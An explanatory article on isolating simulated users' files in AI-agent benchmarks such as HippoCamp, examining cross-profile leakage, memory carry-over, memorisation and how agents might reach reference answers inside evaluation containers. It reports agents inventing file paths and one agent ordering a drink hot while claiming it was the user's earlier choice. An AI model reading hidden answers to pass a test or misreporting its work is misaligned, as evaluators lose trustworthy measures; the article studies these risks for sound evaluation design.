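# Profile-isolated evaluation in benchmarks built from simulated personal files

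## Simulated personal files and the ways an answer can reach a model

Profile-isolated evaluation is a way of testing AI systems that answer questions about a person's private files. The tests use several simulated users, each with documents, photographs, emails and recordings like those on an ordinary computer. A profile consists of one simulated user and all the files and metadata (dates, file paths, locations) on that user's device. Under profile isolation, a system answering a question can reach only the files, metadata and interfaces of the profile the question belongs to. *HippoCamp*, published in April 2026 by Yang, Tian and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the company Synvo AI, applied this rule to a benchmark of three simulated users.

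Evaluators need a rule like this because they want a correct answer about a user to show that the system found and understood that user's files. It doesn't show this if the answer could easily have come from somewhere else.

### Why researchers simulate personal files

Files from real computers would make better test material, but hardly anyone could publish theirs because they include bank statements, medical letters and messages from people who never agreed to take part. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaBench*, found no public dataset that paired users' documents with verified facts about those users, which they attributed to the sensitivity of the data. Without those facts, there is no way to check whether a model's answers are right. *FileGram* (2026), a framework for fitting AI agents to the way someone works with files, adds that collecting text, images and other media from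 the same people is hard in itself.

The term "simulated" covers several kinds of material. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write all their material. It created communities of linked people, gave each person a job, tastes and relatives, and then wrote conversations, assistant chats and purchase histories from which a reader could infer those details. Some of the material is deliberate noise, such as small talk about the weather. *P-ContextBench* (2026) takes a similar approach with logs from several apps, and includes checks for leakage and for whether the hidden facts can be recovered from the logs. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) offers synthetic people for tests of privacy, memory and tool use. *MyPCBench* (2026) provides a single computer set up for Michael Scott, the office manager in the US sitcom *The Office*, so the released machine contains no real person's data.

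Yang and colleagues built their profiles from real people's files instead. They interviewed more than 100 computer users and kept only those with at least 500 user files on their devices, covering at least four of five media types (text, documents, images, video, audio) and at least three months of activity. They then merged the files of several contributors into each profile, replaced names and account details with consistent pseudonyms, and asked the contributors to check the result. Because professionals cannot share client contracts, the legal and financial profiles were short of material, so the team added documents from two public datasets, FinanceBench and LegalBench-RAG, rewritten to fit the fictional identities.

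Yang and colleagues call the product "real-world files", but "reconstructed" is probably a fairer word, because they say that everything privacy-relevant in it is either machine-generated or reproduced without the identifiers.

### HippoCamp's three users and 581 questions

The three users are Bei Weiwei, a student who also makes videos; Adam Turner, a legal executive; and Victoria Anne Clarke, a senior financial analyst. Together they have over 2,000 files totaling 42.4 GB, of which Bei's videos take up about 35.6 GB. Documents make up 27.4% of Bei's files by number, compared with 79.9% of Adam's and 83.5% of Victoria's, so working with Bei's files mostly means interpreting visual and audio material, while working with the other two users' files mostly means reading documents.

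An agent receives a question in plain language, usually written in the first person as the owner of the files, and has to answer it from those files. The 581 questions fall into two families. One is factual retention, which means recovering a specific fact that the files establish. For example, the agent has to identify which of Bei's photographs meets the official requirements for a Japanese visa. It has to find the rules in a PDF among Bei's folders (45 mm square, facing front, no hat, white background), open the candidate photographs and find the only one that meets them.

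Profiling means inferring a habit, preference or plan that no single file states. One example is the question "what do I usually do each week for my health?", where the reference answer draws on calendar events, running logs, photographs, voice memos, notes and emails. The best-scoring system found relevant health records but then reported the routine of the user's pet.

The published difficulty averages (53.8 for factual questions, 89.1 for profiling and 57.5 overall) imply that only about 60 of the 581 questions are profiling questions. For every question, annotators also recorded an evidence set, the smallest set of files they judged sufficient for the correct answer. This set is a single file for 354 questions and, at the other extreme, 111 files for "How long was my last stay in Japan?"

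### The systems and how evaluators score them

The simplest systems in the comparison use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software cuts the user's files into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It also turns the question into a vector, finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it, and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The plain version searches only once, so it can't correct a poor selection. On the health question, the plain RAG system retrieved a Walmart annual report, probably because the word "health" appears in corporate disclosures, and answered that the user had no relevant records. Other systems in the comparison search several times, rewording the query as they go.

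A terminal agent is a language model that acts by typing commands. *DocFS* (2026), a system for answering questions over long documents, has typical commands for listing a folder, matching file names against a pattern, searching file contents for a keyword, and opening a file. The model uses the output of each command to choose the next, until it gives an answer. In HippoCamp, these agents run inside a container, a closed software environment on the evaluators' side, so the evaluators decide what the commands can reach.

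Evaluators have much less control over a hosted agent, which is a commercial product that runs on its provider's platform. HippoCamp uses OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent Mode. The evaluator connects the files and types the question, and the provider determines which tools the agent uses and how it handles images and memory. Yang and colleagues report that the agent often took 10 to 15 minutes per question, and that they frequently had to rerun it because an output was incomplete or lacked file references.

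Scoring happens on two tracks. For accuracy, a second language model (GPT-4o) compares the system's answer with the reference answer and decides whether they match in meaning. It sees the question and the two answers, and nothing about which files the system opened. The other track compares the files a system retrieved or cited, R, with the evidence set, G:

- File recall = |G ∩ R| / |G|, the share of the evidence set that the system found.
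- File precision = |G ∩ R| / |R|, the share of its cited files that belong to the evidence set.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

If the evidence set has four files and an agent cites six, three of them correct, its recall is 75%, its precision 50% and its F1 60%. Yang and colleagues compute these values for each question and then average them. An agent can score well on these measures and still answer incorrectly, or score poorly and answer correctly, so both tracks are worth having.

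In the April 2026 results, ChatGPT Agent Mode came first in both families, with 48.3% accuracy on profiling and 62.8% on factual retention, each averaged over three profiles. A terminal agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second overall, with 30.0% and 48.2%. The remaining systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 models or older retrieval methods. The leaderboard on the *HippoCamp* project page lists the same leader with the same scores and includes no newer model.

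These models are now old, so the figures are not a reliable measure of what current agents can do. The nearest newer evidence comes from a different benchmark. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official ranking, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as fully completing 114 of 184 tasks (62.0%) as of July 2026. Those tasks involve operating Michael Scott's simulated computer across 17 applications, so the result can't be converted into a HippoCamp score, but it would be surprising if the April results were still close to the best that agents can achieve.

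### Four routes around the right user's files

The judge receives only the question and the two answers, so a correct answer earns full credit for accuracy however the system got it. The intended way is to open and read the right user's files, but there are at least four others.

Cross-profile leakage occurs when information from one profile reaches a method while it answers a question about another. This could raise scores on PersonaBench, whose 15 test users include three from each of five communities, where people talk to and about one another. A system that has to name the favourite film of a user's sister should work it out from the user's own documents, but if the sister's files were also within reach, it could look there. HippoCamp's three users have no such built-in ties, so leakage between them might lower scores as much as raise them. For example, Adam's running log would look like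 a plausible answer to a question about Bei's exercise habits.

**Carried-over state** is anything kept from one question to the next, such as changed files, caches, chat history or agent memory. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) describes agent memory as storage that lets an agent keep facts, preferences and past actions across sessions, even though the context window (the text a model can take in at one time) resets. Memory can affect results considerably, and Rijo reports that it raised performance on an internal Anthropic agent evaluation by 39%. In a personal-file benchmark, an agent might note down Adam's court dates and come across the note while planning Victoria's week. This would be leakage through memory instead of through an open folder.

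State can also produce transfer, a change in performance on one profile caused by what a method encountered while working on another. Transfer can happen without any personal fact carrying over. An agent that discovers in Adam's profile that calendar files answer most scheduling questions, and remembers this, may go straight to the calendar in Victoria's profile and do better there. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. State can also carry over between questions about the same user. For example, an answer the agent worked out for one question about Bei may still be available when it gets the next question about Bei.

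**The model's weights.** Memorisation is the storage of documents, facts or answers in a model's weights during training. One of Victoria's questions asks what drove Walmart's revenue growth over four recent quarters. The evidence in her folders consists of public earnings calls and company filings, so a model trained on them could answer without opening any file. Training data may also cover the colleagues and habits of Michael Scott, a television character. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out office work under a long company handbook, alters the specific rules and thresholds in every task so that remembering one version of the handbook does not help with the next.

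Yang and colleagues suspect that some correct answers on HippoCamp came from the models' weights rather than the files. They point mainly to the GPT-5.2 terminal agent, whose factual accuracy of 48.2% was about double its file F1 of 24.6%, as if it were often right without having found the evidence. The paper's separate figures for recall and precision weaken that reading without ruling it out. On factual questions, the agent's file recall was 47.6% and its precision only 18.0%. On average, it found nearly half of the evidence but also cited many other files, which lowers F1 whether or not the model remembered anything. ChatGPT Agent Mode's lower recall of 30.3% on the same questions looks more suspicious, but that system tended to leave out its file references, so it may have read files that it never listed.

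Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's questions or answers, in training or by lookup during a run. In HippoCamp's released data, each question's record contains the reference answer, the paths of the evidence files and a step-by-step rationale. An agent that found the record for the visa question could name the right photograph without looking at any of the photographs. Contamination overlaps with memorisation when a model learns the benchmark's answers in training, but either can occur without the other. In the Walmart case, a model might have memorised the filings without any exposure to the benchmark. When an agent looks up an answer during a run, the answer need not be stored in the model's weights.

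Profile isolation is meant to block the first of these routes, access to another profile's files. Yang and colleagues write that it prevents cross-profile leakage and also ensures that performance does not reflect "benchmark-wide memorization or unintended transfer across users". But restricting which folders an agent can open has no obvious effect on what is already in the model's weights or in notes it saved earlier. The following sections examine how far the restriction affects those other routes.

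## How HippoCamp confines each question to one profile

To keep HippoCamp's users apart, Yang and colleagues sorted the source material so that each profile would hold the files of one believable person, and they give each system access to one profile at a time. Restricting access achieves little if the same document or the same person's diary sits in two profiles, so the sorting matters too.

### Sorting real files into three users

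The team first divided the contributors among the three profiles, which should mean that each contributor's files belong to only one simulated user. This division was meant mainly to give each profile a realistic mix of media types, file formats and folder habits, and to avoid concentrating any one format or way of working in a single profile, rather than to keep the users apart. Where several divisions met these conditions, the team chose the one that put compatible dates, projects and routines together.

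They then checked each profile for contradictions. Calendars, emails, logs and photo metadata had to fit a single timeline. Recurring names and identifiers had to be consistent, and files from the same course, legal case or analysis had to refer to one another correctly. When a check failed, the team reassigned the source or deleted as few conflicting items as possible. They also made small repairs, such as aligning pseudonyms or correcting a file name so that a reference to it worked, but added nothing just to make a user more colourful. Human reviewers checked the finished profiles, and annotators from the contributor groups signed them off.

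Yang and colleagues don't define "source" here. If a source is a contributor's whole collection, reassigning it leaves the users as separate as before, but if it can be part of a collection, one person's files may have ended up in two profiles.

All these checks are for contradictions inside a profile. The pseudonyms, for instance, are "consistent within a profile", but there is no stated rule for a name that appears in two profiles. If two contributors knew each other and the team assigned them to different profiles, both profiles might contain photographs of the same party, or each might contain one side of the same email exchange. Both profiles would still pass the checks.

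Yang and colleagues don't report checking whether profiles share files, people or events. The profiles may not overlap, since the public documents they added went to different users (financial ones to Victoria, legal ones to Adam), and the people behind a student's profile and a financial analyst's may have had little in common. But a search for identical files among about 2,000 is quick to run, and the result would have been worth reporting.

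Each question also comes from a single profile. Annotators from the contributor groups wrote many of the questions about files they knew. Language models generated others from small batches of related files, using different prompts for each user, and human annotators revised or rejected them. A question passed screening only if actual files in the profile could support its answer.

The team also merged near-duplicates, keeping only one question when several asked for the same thing in different words or relied on the same files, the same links between files and the same reasoning. The second test can hardly catch similar questions about different users, because the files will differ. The benchmark also spreads recurring types of profiling question (preferences, habits, scheduling, past events and workflows) over the three users, which leaves plenty of room for transfer. For example, an agent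 that has worked out how to plan an afternoon for Adam has had useful practice for planning one for Victoria.

Most questions also depend on the profile for their meaning. "How long was my last stay in Japan?" has no definite answer until we know who is asking. The published record format has no field for the user. Each user has a separate file of records, and the question numbers seem to restart in each file, so the evaluator's software has to track which file a question came from and attach that user's folders. If it attached Adam's folders to Bei's question about Japan, the wording of the question would not reveal the mistake.

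### One question from record to score

The visa question about Bei's photographs shows how the evaluation works. The evaluator's software loads the question's record, sends a request to the system under test, saves what comes back, and scores it. In simplified form:

```
record = {
  question:  which of my photos meets the Japanese visa rules?
  answer:    Identity/Id photo_1.jpeg
  file_path: policy/Photograph Standard.pdf
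             Identity/Id photo_1.jpeg
  evidence:  the passages and images that support the answer
  rationale: the annotators' steps from question to answer
}

# 1. Load: the evaluator sees the whole record
record = load(user = Bei, question = visa)

# 2. Send: the system gets the question and Bei's files
reply = system(record.question, files = Bei)

# 3. Save
save(reply.answer, reply.files, reply.trace, reply.runtime)

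# 4. Score: the evaluator uses the record again
accuracy = judge(record.question, record.answer, reply.answer)
file_f1  = compare(record.file_path, reply.files)
```

The second step needs the most care because the software has just loaded the reference answer and the evidence paths, and must now pass the question to the system being tested without them. Yang and colleagues write that systems receive only the question as input. They also say the software builds a "unified request object", but they don't list its fields, so a reader can't confirm from this description that nothing else from the record goes into it.

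Letting an agent see a question's record could ruin the test, because even the less obvious fields would help it. Each record also gives the number of files in the evidence set, their media types and the skills the question requires. An agent that knew it needed exactly two files, one document and one image, would have a much easier search.

Profile isolation does not prevent this kind of leak. The answer to Bei's question is information about Bei, so an agent could read it without receiving anything from Adam or Victoria. The evaluator has to keep other users' files away from the agent and, separately, the answers. Yang and colleagues explain the separation between users in much more detail than the protection of the answers. *WildClawBench*, a set of 60 agent tasks that each run in their own container, adds the reference answers and grading scripts only after the agent has finished.

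The software saves the final answer and, if the system provides them, the retrieved files, searches, tool calls and running time. These traces could show whether an agent had opened another user's file, but the published metrics don't count such breaches. Suppose a system cites the two correct files for the visa question and also one of Adam's contracts. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 67% and its F1 is 80%. It would get the same scores if the extra file were one of Bei's holiday photographs, so someone would have to read the trace to notice the breach.

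### What a system may use

Yang and colleagues allow a system to use:

- the file system of the profile the question belongs to;
- the benchmark's own commands and terminal interface, for agents in a container;
- the benchmark's search backend, for retrieval systems.

They rule out:

- public web search;
- document collections from outside the benchmark;
- hidden metadata that the evaluators have not made available to the system;
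- any other source of information from outside the profile.

Read literally, the last item would cover everything a language model learned in training and any note an agent kept from an earlier question. Yang and colleagues do not describe a way to enforce that, so they presumably mean sources that a system consults during the run. The list of allowed channels also omits ChatGPT Agent Mode, which reaches the files through OpenAI's own product.

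The list sets out what systems should do. HippoCamp has three ways of stopping a system from doing anything else, depending on how the system runs.

### Retrieval from an index of one user's files

Five of the nine systems in the main results search the index of passages and vectors that RAG relies on. Standard RAG searches once and can optionally rank the passages a second time. In Self-RAG, a model also grades each passage for relevance, discards the weak ones and, if too little remains, rewrites the query and tries again. Search-R1 and two versions of ReAct alternate between reasoning and searching until they settle on an answer.

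These systems get only what a search returns and don't browse folders, so they can reach only what is in the index. If the evaluators build an index from Bei's files alone, no query can return a passage from Adam's. This isolation is strong and simple because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

Yang and colleagues are less clear about whether they built a separate index for each user. They call the search backend "profile-local" in some places and "benchmark-local" in others, and they write that the RAG systems index "the full file corpus". They most likely mean all the files of one profile, since they set out the isolation rule in the same part of the paper. But they may have built a single index of all three users' files, labeled each passage by user, and used a filter to keep only Bei's passages when a question is about Bei. A correct filter would give much the same results as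 separate indexes, but isolation would depend on the filter working in every search. A search of a separate index for Bei could not return Adam's files, because the index would not contain them.

The difference is worth settling because Standard RAG retrieved a Walmart filing for the weekly health question, and the financial documents that the team added are in Victoria's profile. If the health question is Victoria's, the system chose poorly among her files, but if it is Adam's or Bei's, the search may have crossed into another profile.

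Yang and colleagues don't name the user in this case. The evidence for the answer includes running logs, and another example in the paper describes a runner with legal-aid commitments, presumably Adam. But Victoria may run as well, and Adam could have had a Walmart filing for his own reasons. This is far too little evidence to conclude that the boundary failed. The question records would show whose question it was, and the file listing would show who owned the filing.

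The reader also has to trust that the language models had no other source. Yang and colleagues state that the systems in this group do not access the web. That is easy to arrange for a model running on the team's own machines. Google hosts Gemini 2.5 Flash, so in its case the statement means that the team gave the model no search tool except the local one.

### Terminal agents inside a container

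Three of the tested systems are terminal agents, running on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Each works with a container that holds one user's files, and Yang and colleagues provide five commands for reaching them:

- `list_files` lists the files under the accessible folder, optionally only those whose names match a pattern.
- `return_metadata` gives a file's type, medium, dates and, where available, location, without its contents.
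- `return_txt` gives a structured text version of a file.
- `return_img` turns a file, or a chosen page of it, into an image.
- `return_ori` gives the original file, byte for byte, and its path.

For the visa question, an agent might list Bei's files, read the photograph rules with `return_txt`, and then call `return_img` on each likely portrait. It sees a photograph only if it makes that call and the call succeeds. The software converts the image into a format the model accepts. All three agents have the same commands, so the team can attribute differences in their scores mainly to how well the models search and interpret what they find.

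The container separates users more firmly than the other two arrangements. If the evaluators copied only Bei's files into it, an agent can't open Adam's by guessing a path, ignoring its instructions or finding a bug in one of the commands, because Adam's files aren't there. The reader has to trust that the team filled each container correctly and that it couldn't reach another container, a shared disk or the internet. Yang and colleagues call this arrangement a "vacuum", which suggests that they cut off the network, but they don't describe the network settings.

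How well the answers are protected is harder to judge, partly because the paper contains two accounts of what an agent can do. In the main text, Yang and colleagues describe a container with "native system capabilities", including a Linux terminal and the ability to run Python. In the appendix, they write that all access to files goes through the five commands. Both accounts can be true if the terminal accepts only those commands. If it is an ordinary terminal, though, the agent can read any files in the container's other folders that the permissions allow.

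That matters because the container also holds "benchmark data, metadata, gold text representations", along with conversion tools such as LibreOffice and a small web interface. The team never defines "gold text representations". In this field, "gold" usually describes material that evaluators treat as correct, such as a reference answer, so including it could be harmless or very serious.

The most likely meaning is a set of reliable text versions of the users' files, such as a clean transcript of a voice memo or the text of a scanned letter. The `return_txt` command needs a source for its output, and Yang and colleagues use the same words, "text representation", to describe what it returns. In that case the agent is supposed to see the material, and isolation is unaffected. But the test would be easier than it first appears, because an agent that receives an accurate transcript of a recording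 doesn't have to understand speech, which is one of the abilities the benchmark is meant to measure.

The phrase might instead refer to the annotations. Every question record includes passages supporting the answer, which annotators copied or transcribed from the files. An agent that could search those passages would find the important parts of Bei's folders already picked out. "Benchmark data" is just as vague, since it could mean the users' files alone or also include the question records and their answers.

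Neither the paper nor the project page specifies which meaning is correct, so it is unclear whether an agent could access the annotations. A list of the container's files and their permissions would show whether it could.

The results make it unlikely that agents were routinely copying the reference answers in April 2026. If the answers had been easy to find, a capable agent would probably have scored close to 100%, but the best container agent answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the health question, the GPT-5.2 agent invented a file called `Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt` and then reported that it could not open it, which it would have had little reason to do if it had found the answer. Yang and colleagues found that terminal agents often made up paths and metadata in this way. The results are weaker evidence about later agents, which may explore a container more thoroughly.

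### ChatGPT Agent Mode on OpenAI's platform

ChatGPT Agent Mode doesn't use the container or its five commands, because OpenAI's platform supplies its tools. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these tools "cannot be fully standardized" against those of the container agents. They include the product as a practical reference point and describe it as something like an upper bound on what a hosted agent can do with the benchmark.

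The evaluator keeps users separate by choosing which files to connect. If someone connects a folder with only Bei's files, and the account has no other copy of Adam's or Victoria's, the agent has no obvious way to read theirs. This can work well, but it depends on a person or script changing the connection correctly between users, and on the platform discarding what it indexed for the previous user. Yang and colleagues don't report whether they used one account or three, or how they handled the product's memory.

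The ban on outside information is even harder to verify. HippoCamp states that no system had web access, but it also calls the hosted arrangement "non-vacuum", in contrast to the container. It doesn't explain whether the researchers switched off the product's web access, told the agent not to use it, or checked afterwards that it hadn't. The web could supply the whole answer to a question about Walmart's revenue, though it would be little help with one about Bei's photographs beyond the visa rules.

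This matters more because the hosted agent came first. On Adam's factual questions it scored 90.3%, against 59.2% for the GPT-5.2 agent in the container. Yang and colleagues say that comparisons between the arrangements assume equal access to information but not identical tools, and outsiders can't confirm that the hosted agent's access was equal. Its lead may well come from better tools and longer work on each question, and the paper gives no evidence that it cheated. But the published results can't separate those advantages from any extra information it may have had.

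Outside teams apply for a place on the *HippoCamp* leaderboard by email, and the project page doesn't specify how they must show that they kept the profiles apart. Readers of a new entry will need to know which of the three arrangements produced it.

### What the authors claim for the rule

Yang and colleagues write that isolation makes scores reflect "profile-specific search, perception, and reasoning". The access rule gives different degrees of support to their claims about leakage, memorisation and transfer.

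The claim about cross-profile leakage is the best supported. A system can't read Adam's diary during a question about Bei if the diary isn't in the index, the container or the connected folder. The team limits the claim to what a system can see "at inference time", meaning while it is working on the question. Within that limit, the remaining doubts are whether the evaluators attached the right files each time and whether the profiles share any material.

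Yang and colleagues don't define "benchmark-wide memorization." The phrase could refer to a system that builds up a store of facts from all three users during the evaluation and consults it for every question. Separate indexes and containers make that harder, but they don't erase anything the system saves elsewhere. The phrase could also refer to a model that learned HippoCamp's files or answers in training. Restricting folders can't prevent that, or stop a model from knowing the public documents in the profiles. The team suspects that the GPT-5.2 agent used such knowledge under the isolation rule, so if memorization includes that knowledge, their own reading of the results contradicts the claim.

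The access rule controls which files an agent can open but doesn't require deleting its notes from earlier questions. An agent that keeps such notes could therefore use them in questions about another user, unless its memory is reset between users.

Developers can also carry lessons from one profile to another. A developer might adjust the number of retrieved passages after looking at Bei's results, then test the new setting on Adam, without leaking any personal information. Yang and colleagues report that they ran the systems in their default configurations, which limits this kind of transfer in their own results. That limit would not apply to a team that enters the leaderboard after months of work on the same 581 questions, even if its agent had access to only one user's files at a time.

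## What crosses between users when files or memory are shared

If the HippoCamp team had put all three users' files into one collection, a system answering a question about Bei would have had more than 2,000 files to search, including everything Adam and Victoria had saved. Isolating each user's files prevents this. An agent's notes can also carry information between users, and several research teams measured this in 2026.

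### One search index for three users

A RAG system gives the language model a limited number of passages, perhaps ten. When the index holds only Bei's files, all ten come from those files. With a pooled index, the system may also retrieve passages from Adam's and Victoria's files, and each one takes the place of one of Bei's.

Pooling users' files could mix very unequal amounts of data from each user. One HippoCamp question asks the agent to plan the user's afternoon on 27 October 2025, and all three users have calendar files. Yang and colleagues list these files at about 1 KB for Bei, 13 KB for Adam and 26 KB for Victoria. In a pool, Victoria's would make up almost two-thirds of the calendar data and Bei's less than 3%. If Bei asked for the plan, a search for late-October events could easily return Victoria's, and the resulting plan would look sensible but be useless to Bei.

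In an isolated run, the attached files identify the person a question is about. If the profiles were pooled, the evaluator would have to tell the system who is asking, and the system would have to work out which files belong to that person. Names might not help, because the team made its pseudonyms consistent only within each profile. If Adam and Victoria each had a colleague called Sarah, nothing in the files would show that these were two different people.

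Systems already mix up people within a single profile, as when the best one, ChatGPT Agent Mode, reported the pet's health routine. It answered only 31.2% of Bei's factual questions correctly, about a third of its score on Adam's, and Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of people who appear in Bei's files. If they are right, adding two more users' friends and colleagues would make the problem worse. But Bei's files are also mostly images, video and audio, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the number of people.

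Pooling can even change the order in which a search ranks a user's own files. Many keyword search systems give rare words more weight than common ones, using a quantity called inverse document frequency:

weight of a word = ln(number of files ÷ number of files containing the word)

In an invented example, a student with 700 files asks, "When was my hearing test?" The word "hearing" appears in 5 of the files, and "test" appears in 70, mostly about exams. Two other users have 1,300 files between them. "Hearing" appears in 300 of those files because one of these users works in law, and "test" appears in 30.

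| Word | Student's files alone | Pooled files |
|---|---|---|
| "hearing" | ln(700/5) = 4.94 | ln(2,000/305) = 1.88 |
| "test" | ln(700/70) = 2.30 | ln(2,000/100) = 3.00 |

Suppose a file's score is the sum of the weights of the question's words it contains. A letter from the hearing clinic uses the word "hearing" but calls the test an audiogram, so it scores 4.94 in the student's own index. An exam timetable whose only match with the question is "test" scores 2.30. In the pooled index, the letter falls to 1.88 and the timetable rises to 3.00, so the timetable ranks first, although both files belong to the student. Hiding the other users' files from the results would not restore the order unless the software also recalculated the weights from the student's files alone.

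HippoCamp's retrieval systems compare vectors, and the similarity between a question and a passage doesn't depend on what else is in the index. Pooling users' files would hurt retrieval because passages from different users would compete for places in the results, which a filter by user could prevent. Yang and colleagues nevertheless advise against flattening even one user's files into a single vector index, because that discards the folders, dates and attachments that help show what a file is for.

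Pooling users' files can also raise scores, both when the users are related, as in PersonaBench, and when they are strangers. For example, one user's clean copy of a public document could make up for a stranger's unreadable scan of the same document.

How these effects would balance out in HippoCamp is unknown. Its main results include only isolated runs, so they can't show how many points isolation adds or removes compared with a pooled run.

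The closest measurements concern agents' notes instead of users' files. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a store of many users' preferences and had software retrieve the ten entries most similar to the task. On average, fewer than two of the ten belonged to the user the agent was working for, and agents performed worse than when seven places were reserved for that user. The stores covered 56 users in one benchmark and 20 at a time in the other. HippoCamp has three users, so other users' entries would probably displace fewer of the user's own.

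Crowding doesn't always reduce accuracy much, though. Hu and colleagues also gave agents five notes at a time on how to use websites. When the software searched all the notes at once, 59% of those it picked were about the right website, compared with 95% when it searched that website's notes first. Yet the agents got nearly the same share of steps right (46.8% against 47.5%), perhaps because advice about one shopping site often works on another. Another person's diary is much less likely to help in this way.

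### Learning from other users' tasks

Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent can benefit from work done for other people without picking up those people's tastes. Their system, ShareMem, separates notes into experiences and preferences. Experiences describe how to do a task and which preferences to check, such as what temperature a drink should be. Preferences are the choices themselves, such as extra ice.

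After a task, a language model updates the user's own experiences and is instructed to replace personal details with blanks. A later step merges the accepted changes into a pool that every user's agent can read. Each user's preferences stay separate, and the software, rather than the model, determines whose preferences a search can return.

The team adapted three existing benchmarks for several users and tested four language models on them. Mind2Web involves choosing actions on recorded web pages, VitaBench 2.0 involves deliveries, in-store services and travel, and MemoryCode involves writing code to each user's conventions. The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the two benchmarks with personal preferences. VitaBench figures are average success rates over three trials, and MemoryCode figures are scores out of 100.

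| What the agent could read | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| The user's own preferences | 26.9 | 59.8 |
| Own preferences and own experiences | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| The same, plus other users' experiences | 29.1 | 69.3 |
| The same, plus other users' preferences | 25.9 | 67.4 |

Giving the models the user's own preferences raised scores by far the most. Adding other users' experiences raised them a little further for all four models, by 1.3 to 2.5 points on VitaBench and 0.2 to 2.9 on MemoryCode. Then adding other users' preferences lowered every model's score on both benchmarks, with the largest drop on MemoryCode, where Gemma 4-26B fell from 57.6 to 50.1.

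Sharing helped most when the user's own agent had little relevant experience. Hu and colleagues divided the same Mind2Web tasks among 20 simulated users in different ways. The shared pool added 4.1 points when an agent had no experience of the website it was working on, 1.3 points when it had such experience for about half of the tasks, and nothing when it had experience for nearly all of them.

The benefit of sharing also depended on the quality of the advice in the pool. In a related test, sharing notes based on human demonstrations added 4.7 points, while sharing notes based on agents' own attempts, including their mistakes, added only 0.3.

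The version that also shared preferences reserved at least seven of the ten places for the current user's preferences if enough were available, labeled every entry with the user it belonged to, and instructed the agent not to let other users' preferences override the current user's. To check whether agents followed this instruction, Hu and colleagues had a language model examine the failed tasks in which an agent had seen another user's preferences. The model confirmed misuse in 235 of 6,809 failures on VitaBench (3.5%) and 166 of 4,904 on MemoryCode (3.4%), counting only cases where three repeated judgments agreed.

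In one of these cases, a user had a stored preference for extra ice in a milk tea, while another user had once ordered the same drink hot. The agent ordered the first user's tea hot and described this as that user's earlier choice. In another case, the agent booked a business-class flight to Seoul because a different user liked business class.

A single model judged every case, and nobody measured how many cases of misuse it missed, so the true rate may well be higher. Even so, misuse probably explains only part of the drop in scores. Reserving seven places also means an agent may see seven of its user's preferences instead of ten, and some of the missing ones may have mattered.

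### Private facts planted in task folders

In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared memory picks up addresses, social security numbers and medical notes. Their benchmark, CrossLearnBench, takes tasks from seven existing collections, mostly programming and spreadsheet work, and adds invented private files to the folder where the agent works.

Each of the five simulated users in the main experiment has nine identifying details, which are always private, and fourteen other facts in categories such as health, politics and search history. People disagree about how private such facts are, so each simulated user uses the answers of one respondent to a 2014 Pew Research Center survey. One user regards twelve of the fourteen categories as private, while another regards only one as private.

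Before each attempt, the software writes a half-completed form, such as a loan application, containing all nine identifying details. It spreads three of the other facts across files with ordinary names like `notes.txt`. The agent gets no warning about these files and doesn't need them for the task. Each identifying detail and planted sentence belongs to only one user, so if one turns up in a memory store, the evaluators can tell whose it is.

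The tests check whether the agent opened a planted file, whether one of the facts reached the material from which a language model writes memory entries, and whether it ended up in the user's own memory or another user's. A private fact such as a health condition may stay in its owner's memory and counts as a leak only where others could read it. Identity numbers must not appear in any store.

Wang and colleagues tested their own memory system, MIXUA, on the benchmark. MIXUA has four kinds of store, which differ in who can read them: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, any user with one agent, or everyone. A language model splits the record of each attempt into a reusable part and a protected part, and a separate process writes entries from each. The software keeps entries written from the protected part out of the two kinds of store that other users can read.

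The main experiment tested seven agents, which combined different models and software, over three rounds. By the third round, agents without memory passed 72.0% of tasks, agents with a separate memory for each user-agent pair passed 77.6%, agents with a single memory shared by everyone passed 85.5%, and agents with the best version of MIXUA passed 89.8%. However, the single shared memory handled personal preferences poorly. Users said how they wanted their summary documents written only in the first round, and in later rounds agents with the single shared memory followed those preferences no more often than agents without memory (11%). Agents with MIXUA followed them 80–90% of the time.

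Agents using MIXUA opened a planted file in 11–26% of attempts, so there were many opportunities for private facts to leak. In one attempt, an agent working on a programming puzzle found a planted passport renewal form, and its working record then included the holder's name, address, age and date of birth. The splitting step removed all of these details, and two general lessons from the attempt reached other users.

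Three of the four versions of MIXUA never put a planted private fact in a forbidden store in about 18,000 checks each, and the other did so four times. Document preferences crossed between users more often, appearing in another user's memory in 0.9–4.8% of checks.

Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the memory were personal. They froze the memory stores, gave each agent entries belonging to the wrong user or agent, and set it 20 new tasks. Pass rates hardly changed, but agents followed only about a quarter of the user's document preferences, compared with roughly 90% when they had the right memory. So for this kind of work, an evaluator could not tell from the pass rate alone that an agent had received the wrong person's notes.

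With 100 users, 268,215 checks found no planted private fact in a forbidden store. But MIXUA no longer had an advantage on tasks with that many users. It gained 5.8 points over no memory, while a single common memory gained 7.3. The team ran the experiment only once at that size.

The low leak rates are encouraging, but programming tasks are an easy case in one respect. Solving a puzzle doesn't require a passport holder's address, so a system can discard the address and keep a lesson that is just as useful. An assistant needs private facts to answer questions about personal files.

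### Private, shared and hybrid memory

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) studies work in which useful and private information are mixed. Its 265 invented workplace scenarios cover decisions such as scheduling meetings and discharging hospital patients. In one example, an agent has to know that an employee, Avi, is unavailable from 10 to 11, but the source lists an oncology appointment for Avi at that time.

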